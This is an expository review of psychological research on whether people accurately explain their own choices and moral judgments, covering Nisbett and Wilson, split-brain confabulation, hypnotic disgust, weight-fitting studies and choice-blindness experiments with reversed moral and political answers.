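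On intelligence, the participants' reports correlated almost perfectly with the real effects (0.94), but so did the outsiders' guesses (0.98). On the other three qualities, the participants' reports were inaccurate, with correlations between -0.31 and 0.14, and the outsiders did no better. The two groups agreed closely with each other on all four qualities. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even when people explain themselves correctly, they do so because a common theory happens to fit, such as the theory that good grades suggest intelligence.

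This evidence is clever, but it rests on group averages across only five facts. Suppose the spilled coffee charmed one participant and put off another, and both knew it. Averaging would cancel out the private knowledge the experiment was meant to detect. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but they say this hardly biased the results, since their own guesses about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

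Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, raise a more specific objection to the stockings study, which goes back to a 1978 reply by Smith and Miller. Shoppers usually looked at the stockings one at a time from left to right. A shopper who compares each pair with the one before, and switches to the new pair unless it seems worse, will end up with the last of four identical pairs. Position affects the order in which she looks, but she judges quality at each step, so "quality" correctly describes how she chooses. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who sees a different apartment each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last, a choice nobody would attribute to the unconscious influence of the day of the week.

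The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process, and that a person could hope to observe only the process itself through introspection.

These replies still leave the shopper with a false belief, that one pair of stockings is better than three identical ones. But if she chose that pair because it seemed better, she is right about why she chose it. Nobody knows how many shoppers fit this description, because the interviewers never asked whether people had compared each pair with the last. Some may also have denied being influenced by position simply because admitting it would have sounded silly, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge.

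In the study, no answer that cited a difference between the stockings could also have been correct. Participants had to choose without any basis for choosing and then justify the choice, which encourages people to make up reasons. We can learn little from their behaviour about someone who turned down a job because the pay was too low.

Newell and Shanks add that later studies contradict the claim about outsiders, since people predicted their own responses better than observers could. They also argue that there is little convincing evidence for any unconscious influence on decisions. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that many studies measured awareness badly, but think Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for such influences. The 1977 findings that survive are more limited than the paper's title suggests but still important. People can give a fluent explanation that omits a real influence,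 and their confidence in the explanation doesn't indicate whether it omits one.

### Explanations from a divided brain

The clearest cases of confabulation come from split-brain patients, whose brain hemispheres were surgically disconnected to treat severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere sees only the opposite side of the visual field, and the left hemisphere usually controls speech. An experimenter can show something to the right hemisphere and then ask the patient to explain the response, so that the answer comes from the hemisphere that didn't see it. One man obeyed the command "walk" when it was shown this way, and then said that he wanted a drink.

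In a test by Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux, a patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw while his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. He chose matching pictures, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and to a shovel with his left. The shovel matched the snow, but his left hemisphere, which controlled speech, had not seen the snow. He explained at once that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

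Here the experimenters know what caused an individual choice, which they could not know in the stockings study. The patient had no access to the reason for his choice, yet he explained it without hesitating or saying that he was guessing. That makes it hard to argue that people who can easily explain an action must know why they did it. The case does not show how often healthy people explain themselves this way, since the two halves of their brains share information that his could not.

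### Disgust with an arbitrary trigger

None of these were moral judgments. To test Haidt's theory that feelings drive moral verdicts too, an experimenter must produce a feeling without changing the act being judged. Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, did this with hypnosis. They told highly hypnotisable students that they would feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word and would not remember this instruction. The word was "take" for half of the students and "often" for the other half.

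The students then read six short stories about offences, such as shoplifting or a sexual relationship between second cousins. Each story had two versions with the same meaning. For example, a congressman "will take bribes from" the tobacco lobby in one version and "is often bribed by" it in the other. Each student saw the trigger word in three of the stories. The researchers analysed responses from only the 45 of the 64 students who had forgotten the instruction.

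Students rated the wrongness of stories containing their trigger word at 73.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 64.7 for stories without it. The effect varied widely between stories. The word raised the rating for the cousins from 43 to 68, but made no difference for a man who ate his dead dog, which students found very disgusting anyway. In a second experiment with 63 students, the overall difference fell from about nine points to about four, and was statistically significant on only one of two tests.

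The second experiment is better known for a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative, chooses discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. Students who read this without their trigger word rated its wrongness 2.7 on average, and those who read it with the word rated it 14.0. Some of them tried to explain what was wrong with Dan. One wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something," and another called him a popularity-seeking snob. Others gave up and said they didn't know why it was wrong but it was, much like the people who condemned Julie and Mark.

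These comments are probably the most vivid examples of moral confabulation in the literature. An innocent sentence had made these students feel sick, and they found a fault in Dan to match the feeling. But Wheatley and Haidt quote only a handful of comments and do not say how many students invented a reason. A rating of 14 is also close to the "not at all morally wrong" end of the scale, so most students can't have condemned Dan severely.

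For the real offences, the trigger may explain only part of the verdict. A student who rated the congressman's bribery at 91 with the trigger word would probably have rated it at about 79 without it. If she says that he is corrupt and a hypocrite, she has left out the cause of the last 12 points but may have given the correct reason for the first 79. Her explanation would then be incomplete rather than false. Nisbett and Wilson make a similar concession about some of their own studies, where the factor they varied may have mattered less than the one people reported.

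*Pollution and Purity in Moral and Political Judgment* treats the hypnosis study as support for the view that disgust amplifies moral judgment, making wrong acts seem more wrong. The claim that disgust can make an innocent act seem wrong is stronger, and the study's only evidence for it is the story about Dan.

Even the amplifying effect is now doubtful. Other experimenters had tried to produce it with bad smells, dirty rooms and unpleasant films. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies that induced disgust unrelated to the act being judged. On average, disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, a very small effect. It disappeared when Landy and Goodwin corrected for journals' tendency to publish studies that find an effect. A project led by Eric Ghelfi, published in 2020, repeated one of the more striking experiments, in which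 a bitter drink had made people's moral judgments harsher. Eleven research teams tested more than 1,100 people and found no such effect.

Even if both results hold, the hypnotised students may have felt disgust, and some people's moral judgments may sometimes depend on a passing feeling. Hypnosis may produce a stronger or better-timed reaction than a bitter drink does, and Wheatley and Haidt selected people who were unusually open to suggestion. But because of that selection, their students are a poor guide to how people normally judge. If a bad smell in the room barely affects moral verdicts, it can't be the hidden cause of many of them.

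### Principles that people follow without stating

The philosopher Joshua May makes a more general case against the sceptics in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018). He argues that they need to find an influence on moral judgment that is both powerful and morally irrelevant, and that they rarely do. Incidental disgust is irrelevant, but its effects are slight, and they usually change how wrong an act seems rather than whether it seems wrong. Other influences, such as whether someone caused harm on purpose, are powerful but ought to affect moral judgment. Unlike Haidt, May also counts unconsciously applying a principle as reasoning.

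Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser had tested in 2006 whether people can state the principles that their verdicts follow. They asked people to judge pairs of cases that were alike except in one respect, many of them variations on the story of the runaway trolley. They were interested in three principles:

- Harm that someone causes by acting is worse than harm that they allow by doing nothing.
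- Harm that someone uses as a means to a goal is worse than harm that they foresee as a side effect.
- Harm that involves touching the victim is worse than harm that does not.

People's verdicts depended on action, physical contact, and whether the harm was a means or a side effect. The researchers then showed people two cases they had judged differently and asked them to justify the difference. Most could do so when the cases differed in action or contact, but only about a third could when the harm was a means in one case and a side effect in the other. For example, many people think it worse to stop a trolley with a man's body than to divert it onto a track where it will hit him, though he dies in both cases and five others survive. Those who can't say why may claim they must have misread one of the cases, or may mention a detail that is the same in both.

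This is better evidence than the hypnosis study that people's moral explanations leave out something important, because the omitted principle systematically affects their verdicts. But it doesn't make the verdicts look arbitrary, since philosophers have defended the distinction between means and side effects for centuries as the doctrine of double effect. A person who follows it without being able to state it is like a native speaker who follows rules of grammar they have never heard of.

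The results for physical contact suggest a different problem. Some people accurately identified contact as the cause of their verdict but did not think it should have made a difference. A correct explanation can therefore count against a verdict. Experiments of this kind cannot determine whether a cause that a person rejects could still be one of their values.

There is good evidence for May's claim that powerful influences are often relevant ones. Guglielmo's (2015) review, *Moral judgment as information processing*, finds that people's moral verdicts depend heavily on what the person being judged caused, intended, wanted and believed. In one of the reviewed experiments, by Cushman, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class and may or may not burn her partner. People's judgments of how wrong her action was depended on whether she wanted to burn him and whether she thought she would, and hardly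 at all on whether she did. Their judgments of how much she was to blame also depended on whether she burned him.

May's argument is less secure where relevant facts are open to interpretation. Cushman told his participants what Jenny wanted and believed, but in ordinary life people have to guess. Guglielmo describes a group of theories in which an earlier moral judgment shapes the guess, as it may have shaped beliefs about harm to Julie and Mark. Someone who dislikes Jenny may decide that she burned her partner on purpose and then give this relevant reason for condemning her.

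### Comparing the weights people report with the weights they use

The studies so far looked for mistakes. To find out how often people are right, a researcher needs choices in which several things matter to different degrees, and a way to measure how much each one mattered to a particular person. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) developed such a test in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table described each option by nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each feature. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices.

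A person's choices can reveal how much weight they give to different features. As a simplified example, suppose that each feature of a home has a score from 0 to 1, and that Ana values a home by multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results. She chooses between two homes that differ only in size and kitchen. The first scores 0.5 higher on size, and the second scores 0.7 higher on its kitchen. Ana takes the first, so 0.5 times her weight for size must be greater than 0.7 times her weight for the kitchen. If her weight for size is 1, her weight for the kitchen must be below about 0.71.

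In another choice, one home scores 0.2 higher on size and the other 0.8 higher on its kitchen. Ana takes the one with the better kitchen, so her weight for the kitchen must be above 0.25. Each further choice can narrow the range. Since people are not perfectly consistent, a computer looks for the weights that make all their choices most likely, even if some choices don't fit.

Suppose the computer calculates the weights in the second column below. Ben made the same choices as Ana, so his fitted weights are the same, but he gives a different account of them.

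| Feature | Weight fitted to the choices | Weight Ana reports | Weight Ben reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Kitchen | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Quiet | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Decor | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Correlation with fitted weights | | 0.91 | 0.18 |

Each column of weights averages 0.4. To get Ana's correlation, we subtract this average from each weight, multiply each fitted difference by the matching reported one, and add the products: (0.6 × 0.4) + (0 × 0.2) + (-0.2 × -0.3) + (-0.4 × -0.3) = 0.42. Dividing by 0.46, which reflects how spread out the two sets of weights are, gives 0.91. The same calculation for Ben gives 0.18. Ana slightly exaggerates how much the kitchen mattered to her but knows that she chose mainly by size. Ben thinks he chose by the kitchen, but his choices show that he didn't.

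Most real participants resembled Ana. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films, where participants knew they would have to watch the trailer of one of the films they chose. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82.

These results surprised decision scientists. Morris and colleagues described the task with homes to 147 of them and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their average guess was 0.44, and the highest was 0.80, which only three of them gave.

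Morris and colleagues also repeated the comparison with outsiders, one person at a time. Each observer saw all the choices that one participant had made, and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights correctly. The observers' average correlation was lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Participants therefore knew something about their choices that an attentive, motivated observer could not work out. This contradicts what Nisbett and Bellows found. The difference in method probably matters, because Morris and colleagues did not average out individual differences.

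Participants may not have observed their own thinking directly. Observers did reasonably well, so participants could have learned a good deal from watching their own choices. A participant may also have known before the study that she hates small homes. Morris and colleagues found no sign that people with more experience of choosing homes or films reported more accurately, which counts against prior knowledge as the explanation, but they accept that they haven't ruled it out. For someone who wants to use the reports, their accuracy matters more than where the knowledge came from.

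People knew less about how they had combined the features. Some add everything up, as Ana does. Others use a shortcut, such as counting how many features favour each home and ignoring by how much. Only 35% to 47% of participants correctly identified which combination of shortcuts, if any, they had used. That is well above the one in six expected from guessing, but most people still got at least part of the method wrong. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone adds up weighted features, but only 40% of these participants did, so some people in earlier studies may have looked mistaken even though they had described themselves correctly.

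Accuracy also varied widely between people, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the personal characteristics measured, including how insightful people thought they were, explained much of this variation, so someone like Ben probably doesn't know that he is unusual.

### When reports fail and when they succeed

The studies of stockings and homes asked about different things, so their findings are compatible. Morris and colleagues listed every feature in a table, told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and asked about each feature by name. Nisbett and Wilson asked an open question about a cause that nobody had reason to consider. It is much easier to say how much a kitchen mattered than to realise unprompted that the order of the options did. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less aware of influences that aren't set out so plainly, and that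 in choices about other people they may not want to notice or admit a bias.

Nisbett and Wilson had predicted much of this pattern. They expected people to report the real cause accurately when it is easy to notice and plausible, and when there are few other plausible causes. For example, someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will correctly give that as the reason. They expected people to miss the influence of the order in which things appear, comparisons with whatever came just before, and the setting. They also expected people to overlook nonverbal cues, such as a tone of voice, and things that did not happen, such as a colleague not saying hello. They predicted that delay would make reports less accurate, because people forget the real cause and substitute a likely one.

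People can identify the reasons for some of their moral verdicts better than others. A person who condemns a bribe has an obvious and plausible reason, and these experiments give no evidence that such reasons are usually false. A person who condemns one of two nearly identical trolley cases may sense a difference between them but be unable to put it into words. The hypnotised students who condemned Dan were least able to explain their verdict, because the researchers had hidden its cause from them and the story contained no real reason to condemn him.

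However, researchers don't have to rely on the report alone. The method that Morris and colleagues used for homes would also work for the man who condemned his neighbour for reading her daughter's diary. A researcher could give him many such cases, varying whether the girl finds out, whether she is in danger, and whether he likes the mother. If he says that he cares about trust, the fitted weights will show whether his verdicts are consistent with that or depend mostly on whether he likes the mother. The researcher has to think of the mother's likeability in advance, because the method can only measure the influence of something that varies from case to case.

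## Choice blindness: defending an answer one did not give

The experiments with word pairs and stockings showed that some people in a group must be wrong about the reasons for their choices, but couldn't identify those people. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden found a way to do so. They let a person choose between options without influencing the choice, then present the rejected option as the chosen one and ask for reasons. If the person praises something that only the rejected option has, the explanation can't be an account of the original choice.

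### Two photographs and a hidden card

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, first tested choice blindness with photographs of women's faces. Each of the 120 participants judged 15 pairs. The experimenter held up two photographs, and the participant pointed to the more attractive face. The experimenter laid both face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some trials the participant had to pick it up and explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. He kept back the photograph the participant had chosen and slid the rejected face across, covering the move with his sleeve. The whole exchange took about two seconds.

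Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) during the task. For this *concurrent detection*, the researchers counted any sign of noticing, including a remark that something had gone wrong with the choice. *Retrospective detection* means saying nothing during the task but reporting the swap later. To find such cases, an interviewer asked participants what they thought of the experiment, then whether anything had seemed odd, and finally explained the trick and asked whether they had noticed anything like it. Those who said yes picked out the photographs they thought were wrong. Even including people who also picked out photographs that had not been swapped, total detection was no more than 26%.

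Participants had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to look at each pair. Unlimited time helped a little, but even participants with unlimited time and less similar faces noticed no more than 27% of swaps on the spot. Across all conditions, the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Before revealing the trick, the interviewer described such an experiment to the participants who had noticed nothing and asked whether they would have spotted a swap, and 84% of them said yes.

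Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those for the wrong face as emotional, detailed and confident as the others. Some explanations fitted only the face the participant was holding. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman but was handed a photograph of a dark-haired one might say he chose her for her dark hair. Others fitted only the face the participant had first chosen, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman says he liked her smile. These participants had accepted the wrong photograph but were still describing their real choice.

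The effect also occurs with taste and smell. The same group later let shoppers taste jams and smell teas, then secretly swapped the samples before asking them to explain their preferences. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple jam was replaced with bitter grapefruit.

### Moral opinions turned round

Few people care much which of two strangers is prettier, so these results might be weak evidence about convictions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) therefore tried the trick on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Of these people, 81 rated general principles, such as the claim that a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The other 79 rated statements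 on issues from Swedish public debate, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

The survey had two pages, attached to a clipboard. The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper over part of the first page so that it blended in. Participants rated the statements on the slip, which covered opposite statements printed on the page. When they folded the first page over the back of the clipboard to reach the second, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there and came off the page. When they turned back, their marks were beside the reversed statements. A person who had given an 8 to the statement that surveillance ought to be forbidden now seemed to have given an 8 to the statement that it ought to be permitted.

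Participants then read aloud and explained three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. To avoid misunderstandings, the experimenter first put each answer into words ("So you do agree that...?"). The researchers left out answers at the midpoint of the scale, since reversing the statement doesn't change a neutral opinion.

Participants immediately noticed 33.8% of the reversed principles and 48.6% of the reversed issues. Those who noticed thought they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and almost nobody suspected a trick. In the interview afterwards, participants claimed to have noticed a further 8% to 11% of the principles (the article gives both figures) and 1.4% of the issues. In all, they caught nearly half of the individual reversals, but 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two. Commentators often quote the 69%, which is higher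 than the share of reversals missed because each participant had two chances to miss one.

Hall and his colleagues had expected people to miss more reversed principles than reversed issues, because an abstract statement leaves more room for exceptions. Participants who described themselves as politically active did miss more of the principles, but for everyone else it made no difference how abstract the statement was.

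Participants could accept a reversed answer without arguing for it, so three raters read transcripts of their explanations without knowing the original answers. The researchers had removed the experimenter's words and any mention of the direction of the rating. They counted an explanation as a reversal only if all three raters thought it supported the new position. By this standard, 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

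They also argued about as strongly as the marked answer indicated. Raters' estimates of a person's position correlated with the marked answer at 0.71 when it had been reversed and at 0.59 when it had not. People who had opposed surveillance now spoke in favour of it, mildly or firmly depending on how strongly they had opposed it. These participants seem to have inferred their opinion from the marked answer and then looked for arguments to support it.

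This seems to strongly support Haidt's view that people find reasons to fit a verdict they already have. But as Hall and colleagues point out, it also poses a problem for him. If a quick feeling of right or wrong produces most moral verdicts, the reversed statements should have felt wrong, yet participants mentioned no such feeling for about half of the reversals. A defender of Haidt might reply that intuitions respond to acts and events, whereas these participants were explaining answers they believed they had already given and had no new case to judge.

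### Two elections

In a second survey, reported in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers to political questions during the last stretch of Sweden's 2010 general election campaign. Participants marked how they intended to vote, then rated 12 statements on which the left-wing and right-wing coalitions disagreed, for example that gasoline taxes should go up. Meanwhile, the experimenter filled in a second sheet with answers that favoured the other coalition, and stuck it over the original before asking participants to explain their answers.

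The experimenter altered an average of 6.8 answers for each of 113 participants and asked them to explain roughly four of the altered answers. Participants corrected 22%. The experimenter then added up the answers in front of them to see which coalition they agreed with more. For 92% of participants, the total contradicted their voting intention (or, if they were undecided, their original answers), and all of these participants accepted the total as their own.

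When participants marked their voting intention again at the end, 10% had moved from one coalition to the other and 19% had gone from certain to undecided. Voting intentions hardly changed in a control group of 47 people with unaltered answers. The researchers conclude that 48% of participants were open to changing coalitions, whereas at most 10% of voters were undecided in the polls. However, the 48% includes 12% who were undecided both before and after, and a voting intention marked minutes after such a surprise may not last until polling day.

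The shift in voting intentions did not recur in Argentina. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) hired three trained magicians to run a similar survey in Buenos Aires shortly before the second round of the 2015 presidential election. The 56 participants noticed 40% of the altered answers that they had to explain, and none of those who had named a candidate switched when the altered total favored the other one. Some said they felt too strongly to vote for the other side, and others said the questions had missed what they cared about. In an online version, about 5% of the 2,472 people who saw altered answers changed their voting intention, not significantly more than the 3.9% in a control group.

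People can evidently defend an answer about a tax that they did not give without abandoning their party. About half of the Swedes who were not swayed by the altered total said that they went by their ideology or by how they had voted before. Their party loyalty rests on more than their views on 12 issues, so an experimenter can reverse several of those views without affecting it. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found Democrats and Republicans equally susceptible to false feedback about their answers. The feedback was flattering because it made people look open-minded, and the paper says they might have resisted being called "wishy-washy".

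The table shows how often people noticed altered answers at the time, and what the researchers took as a sign of noticing.

| Experiment | What counted as noticing | Share noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Faces on cards (Johansson and colleagues) | Any sign during the trial | 13% |
| Moral principles (Hall and colleagues, 2012) | Any sign after reading the statement aloud | 33.8% |
| Current moral issues (Hall and colleagues, 2012) | Any sign after reading the statement aloud | 48.6% |
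| Swedish election (Hall and colleagues, 2013) | Correcting the answer | 22% |
| Argentine election, face to face (Rieznik and colleagues) | Signs that something was wrong with the answer | 40% |
| Argentine election, online (Rieznik and colleagues) | Saying yes when asked whether they would like to change the answer | 45% |

These percentages measure somewhat different things. In the online survey, for example, someone could want to change an answer after reconsidering it, without realising it was not theirs. But in every experiment, people accepted more than half of the altered answers.

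### Memory, misreading, politeness and weak opinions

People may miss a change to their answer because they have forgotten what they said. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) tested this in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. They asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic they found 20 faces, from 1 to 10. The computer then showed participants their ratings again and asked them to give reasons for half of them, including three that it had moved by three points. Participants noticed 40.5% of the changes. Later the researchers told them that some ratings had been false, without saying which, and asked them to recall their original ones.

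Participants recalled their exact original rating for 52.3% of the changes they had noticed and 42.7% of those they had missed, which was not a statistically significant difference. They gave the false rating for fewer than 3% of the altered ratings. Their answers were within one point of their original rating 84.5% of the time. So most people who let a false rating pass could still give something close to the true one.

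Participants may not have remembered their first rating, as Sagana and colleagues acknowledge. They could have looked at the face again and formed the same impression. That would weaken the conclusion about memory, but it would also mean that the first rating was not arbitrary, since the person arrived at it twice. Memory does matter for some materials. The best-known experiments used unfamiliar faces, which people are bad at remembering.

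Misreading probably explains only a few of the survey results, even though one word separates "forbidden" from "permitted". Participants who misread the original statement would sincerely defend the reversed version, because it would express their real opinion. This must happen occasionally, but people with unaltered answers mostly argued for the position they had marked, so they can't have misread many of the statements. Participants whose answers were altered are also unlikely to have misread the reversed version, since they read it aloud and heard the experimenter repeat it. In an early computer version of the face experiment, Johansson and colleagues tracked participants' eyes. The participants looked at the pictures both before and after choosing, but detected only 37% of the swaps.

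Others suspect that participants notice but are too polite to object. In the moral survey, the researchers tried to make objecting easy by telling people that they had no agenda and would not judge anyone's opinions. Participants could also blame a slip of the pen. The researchers also argue that people who had just defended the wrong view had a reason to claim in the final interview that they had noticed, and that most seemed truly surprised.

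Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, looked for a link with personality. They gave 87 German pupils aged 11 to 16 a questionnaire about their need for approval, and found no significant correlation between their scores and whether they reported a swap. This counts against a simple version of the politeness theory, in which people who like to please keep quiet, but almost anyone might hesitate to tell an experimenter that he has made a mistake. The Argentine results are more informative. The online participants had no experimenter to offend and were directly invited to change their answers, yet they asked to change only slightly more of the altered answers than people on the street had noticed.

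The remaining possibility is that people accept a reversed answer because they never cared about the original. In both versions of the moral survey, the more strongly people had agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to notice its reversal. In the face-to-face survey in Buenos Aires, detection rose from 14% for the weakest opinions to 40% for the strongest. But reversing a strong rating also changes it more. A change from 9 to 1 is more conspicuous than one from 6 to 4, so people may have reacted to the size of the change rather than to their own conviction.

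Weak opinions can't fully explain why people miss reversals. When participants missed the reversal of a moral opinion, their original rating was an average of 4.4 points from the reversed one on the nine-point scale, so these opinions were not generally near the middle. Even when participants had given the most extreme rating possible, they missed 31.4% of the reversals.

General self-descriptions did not predict who would notice the reversals. People who said they had strong moral opinions caught no more of them than others, and in the Swedish election survey neither political engagement nor certainty made a difference. But these descriptions were about the person in general, and someone with strong moral opinions may never have thought about a particular issue in the moral survey, such as whether it is wrong to buy sex in a country where prostitution is legal.

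Raising the stakes had mixed results. Sauerland and colleagues told some of the pupils that their headmaster would use their choices, such as between two kinds of classroom chair, to decide what to buy. About one in ten noticed the swapped chair at the time, whether or not they believed this. Results were inconsistent among children aged 7 to 10 who chose between toys. Choosing a classroom chair is also very different from holding a moral conviction, so a stronger test would involve choices that people cared about before the experiment.

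### Noticing without saying so

Only about 10% of the same pupils wrote anything about the wrong chair when they gave their reasons. In a questionnaire afterwards, they read that the experimenters had altered some participants' choices, and they had to say whether this had happened to them and with which picture. More than half correctly picked the chair. So many pupils are very unlikely to have guessed right, because there were five choices to pick from and the researchers didn't count anyone who named a swap that had not happened. Either the pupils had noticed at the time and not said so, or they worked it out later from memory.

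Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tried to tell these apart. They asked 41 people to choose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer. Eight times, the computer then showed the rejected photograph for five seconds before participants had to explain why they had picked it. Participants reported 56% of these swaps immediately. At the end, the researchers explained the manipulation and gave participants a sheet with all the pairs. Participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported earlier, and seldom picked an unswapped pair.

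Ten of the 41 never objected during the task, but afterwards they could identify an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. They knew they were justifying a choice they had not made, so their false explanations were not confabulation, which is sincere.

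The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised or aroused. The pupils widened more after a swap than after an ordinary trial, whether or not the person reported the swap. In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of faces. They reported 60% of the swaps and later identified only 29% of the rest, but their pupils widened even for swaps that they neither reported nor identified.

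That last result could mean that these people noticed the swap and then forgot which of 30 similar pairs it was, or that their eyes reacted to a mismatch they never became aware of. The researchers prefer the first explanation, because nearly everyone said afterwards that they had noticed changes. Pupil size alone can't settle the question, since swapped trials could be distinguished from ordinary ones by pupil size only 61% to 66% of the time, and it did not predict who would speak up. The identifications are not conclusive either, because someone who remembers explaining one photograph and now prefers the other could infer a swap without having noticed it at the time.

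Comparison with the card trick suggests that silent noticing depends heavily on the set-up. At the end of their first experiment, before explaining the swaps, Grassi's group asked participants whether anything had been special about it, and 30 of 41 mentioned the changed pictures. Johansson and colleagues reported that they would have recorded only one retrospective detection in their whole study if they had ended their interviews after a similar question. Grassi's participants saw eight swaps instead of three and could suspect a software error or a wrong key press, explanations unavailable to someone who has just picked up a card from the table. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to sleight of hand, though they see no reason why silent noticing should happen only at a computer. Their results discredit the assumption that participants who don't report a swap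 haven't noticed it, but they don't show how many people kept silent in the 2005 study or on the moral survey.

In the online survey in Argentina, people were less confident in altered answers than in their real ones, even when they did not ask to change them. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. Part of the effect could come from the display, which always placed the altered answer near the middle of the scale, where people may feel less sure of their answers. But the lower confidence is also what one would expect if people vaguely sensed that something was off and dismissed it.

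Whether they dismiss it may depend on how much they trust the experimenter. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) gave 77 students the face task on a computer, with swaps on the 7th, 10th and 14th of 15 trials. Students explained a choice by clicking a button such as "Eyes" or "Nose", and one button was labelled "I chose the other card". After the eighth trial, about two thirds of the students saw a fake error message and fetched help. An actor posing as a researcher then dealt with the problem, either confidently or while admitting that he didn't really know how.

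| Share of students who noticed | 7th trial (before the error) | 10th trial | 14th trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent researcher | 15% | 11% | 15% |
| Incompetent researcher | 11% | 44% | 30% |
| No error message | 13% | 13% | 29% |

The groups were small, and by the last swap the difference between them was no longer significant. But the jump on the tenth trial was large, and the students who had met the incompetent researcher did not claim swaps where there were none, so they were not just more suspicious in general. In two further experiments, the researchers lowered people's expectations beforehand, through a conversation in the waiting room or an online welcome message, and again found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

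Marchant and colleagues explain this as a matter of weighing evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the feeling "that's not the one I picked" comes up in 90% of swaps and 10% of ordinary trials. A student who trusts the laboratory expects an accidental swap once in 100 trials. In 1,000 trials, she would expect to have the feeling in 9 of 10 swaps and 99 of 990 ordinary trials. The feeling would be right in only 9 of 108 cases, or 8%, so she sensibly ignores it. If the laboratory seems so careless that she expects 200 swaps, the feeling would be right in 180 of 260 cases, or 69%, so she speaks up, even though her memory of the choice is no better.

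On this account, a person can accept a false record without being blind to her own preferences. She has weak evidence from her own mind and apparently strong evidence from the card in her hand, so she trusts the card. However, an explicit warning may have less effect than a visible mistake. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, a study of eyewitnesses, warnings helped people detect a change faster but not more often.

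People may also detect more swaps if someone helps them pay attention to their own choice. According to Marchant's group, Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) found that participants detected 33% of swaps under the usual procedure but 80% after a guided interview about how they had chosen, one of the largest improvements in the literature. The interview might have given people access to their real reasons, or made them look harder and remember the choice better. In either case, they had the information they needed but little reason to use it under the usual procedure.

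### What an accepted swap measures

When someone does not object to a swapped answer, the researcher learns how firmly that person holds their original answer a few moments later, when shown a record that contradicts it. The person's defense of the swapped answer shows how readily they can produce reasons for the opposite view. Neither finding directly shows why they gave the original answer, or whether they had a reason for it.

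Explanations of swapped choices sound the same as explanations of real ones. Johansson and colleagues mention the more radical possibility that people make up ordinary explanations as well, and truthful reports are the exception. But explanations can sound alike and have different origins. In an ordinary trial, the person also still has the option they preferred, whereas a swap takes it away. After a swap, the participants who praised a solemn woman's smile were still giving their real reason. Finding out how often ordinary explanations are accurate requires a method like the one Morris and colleagues used for homes and films.

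The results also don't settle whether people had an opinion before somebody asked. If an opinion is real only when the person holding it would notice a reversal, then half of the Swedes in the park had no real opinion about some of the best-known moral issues of the day. Hall and colleagues find this hard to believe. They also doubt the alternative, that the survey failed to capture what people really thought, because participants defended the reversed answers so convincingly and because most other surveys would then be meaningless too. Participants never filled out a clean copy of the survey afterward, so we don't know whether they would have gone back to their first answers, as people did with the faces they had rated for sympathy.

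The arguments people gave also call for caution because a reason offered for a reversed answer may express a value the person holds without being evidence of the answer they first gave. Someone who opposes mass surveillance can still think that it would catch some terrorists. If she mentions this when the page says that she supports surveillance, she is citing a real concern but misreporting how she weighed it against privacy. Many moral questions have something to be said on both sides, and Hall's group suggests that a person who could never be led to see the other side of the conflict between Israel and Hamas, another issue in the survey, might be rigid rather than principled.

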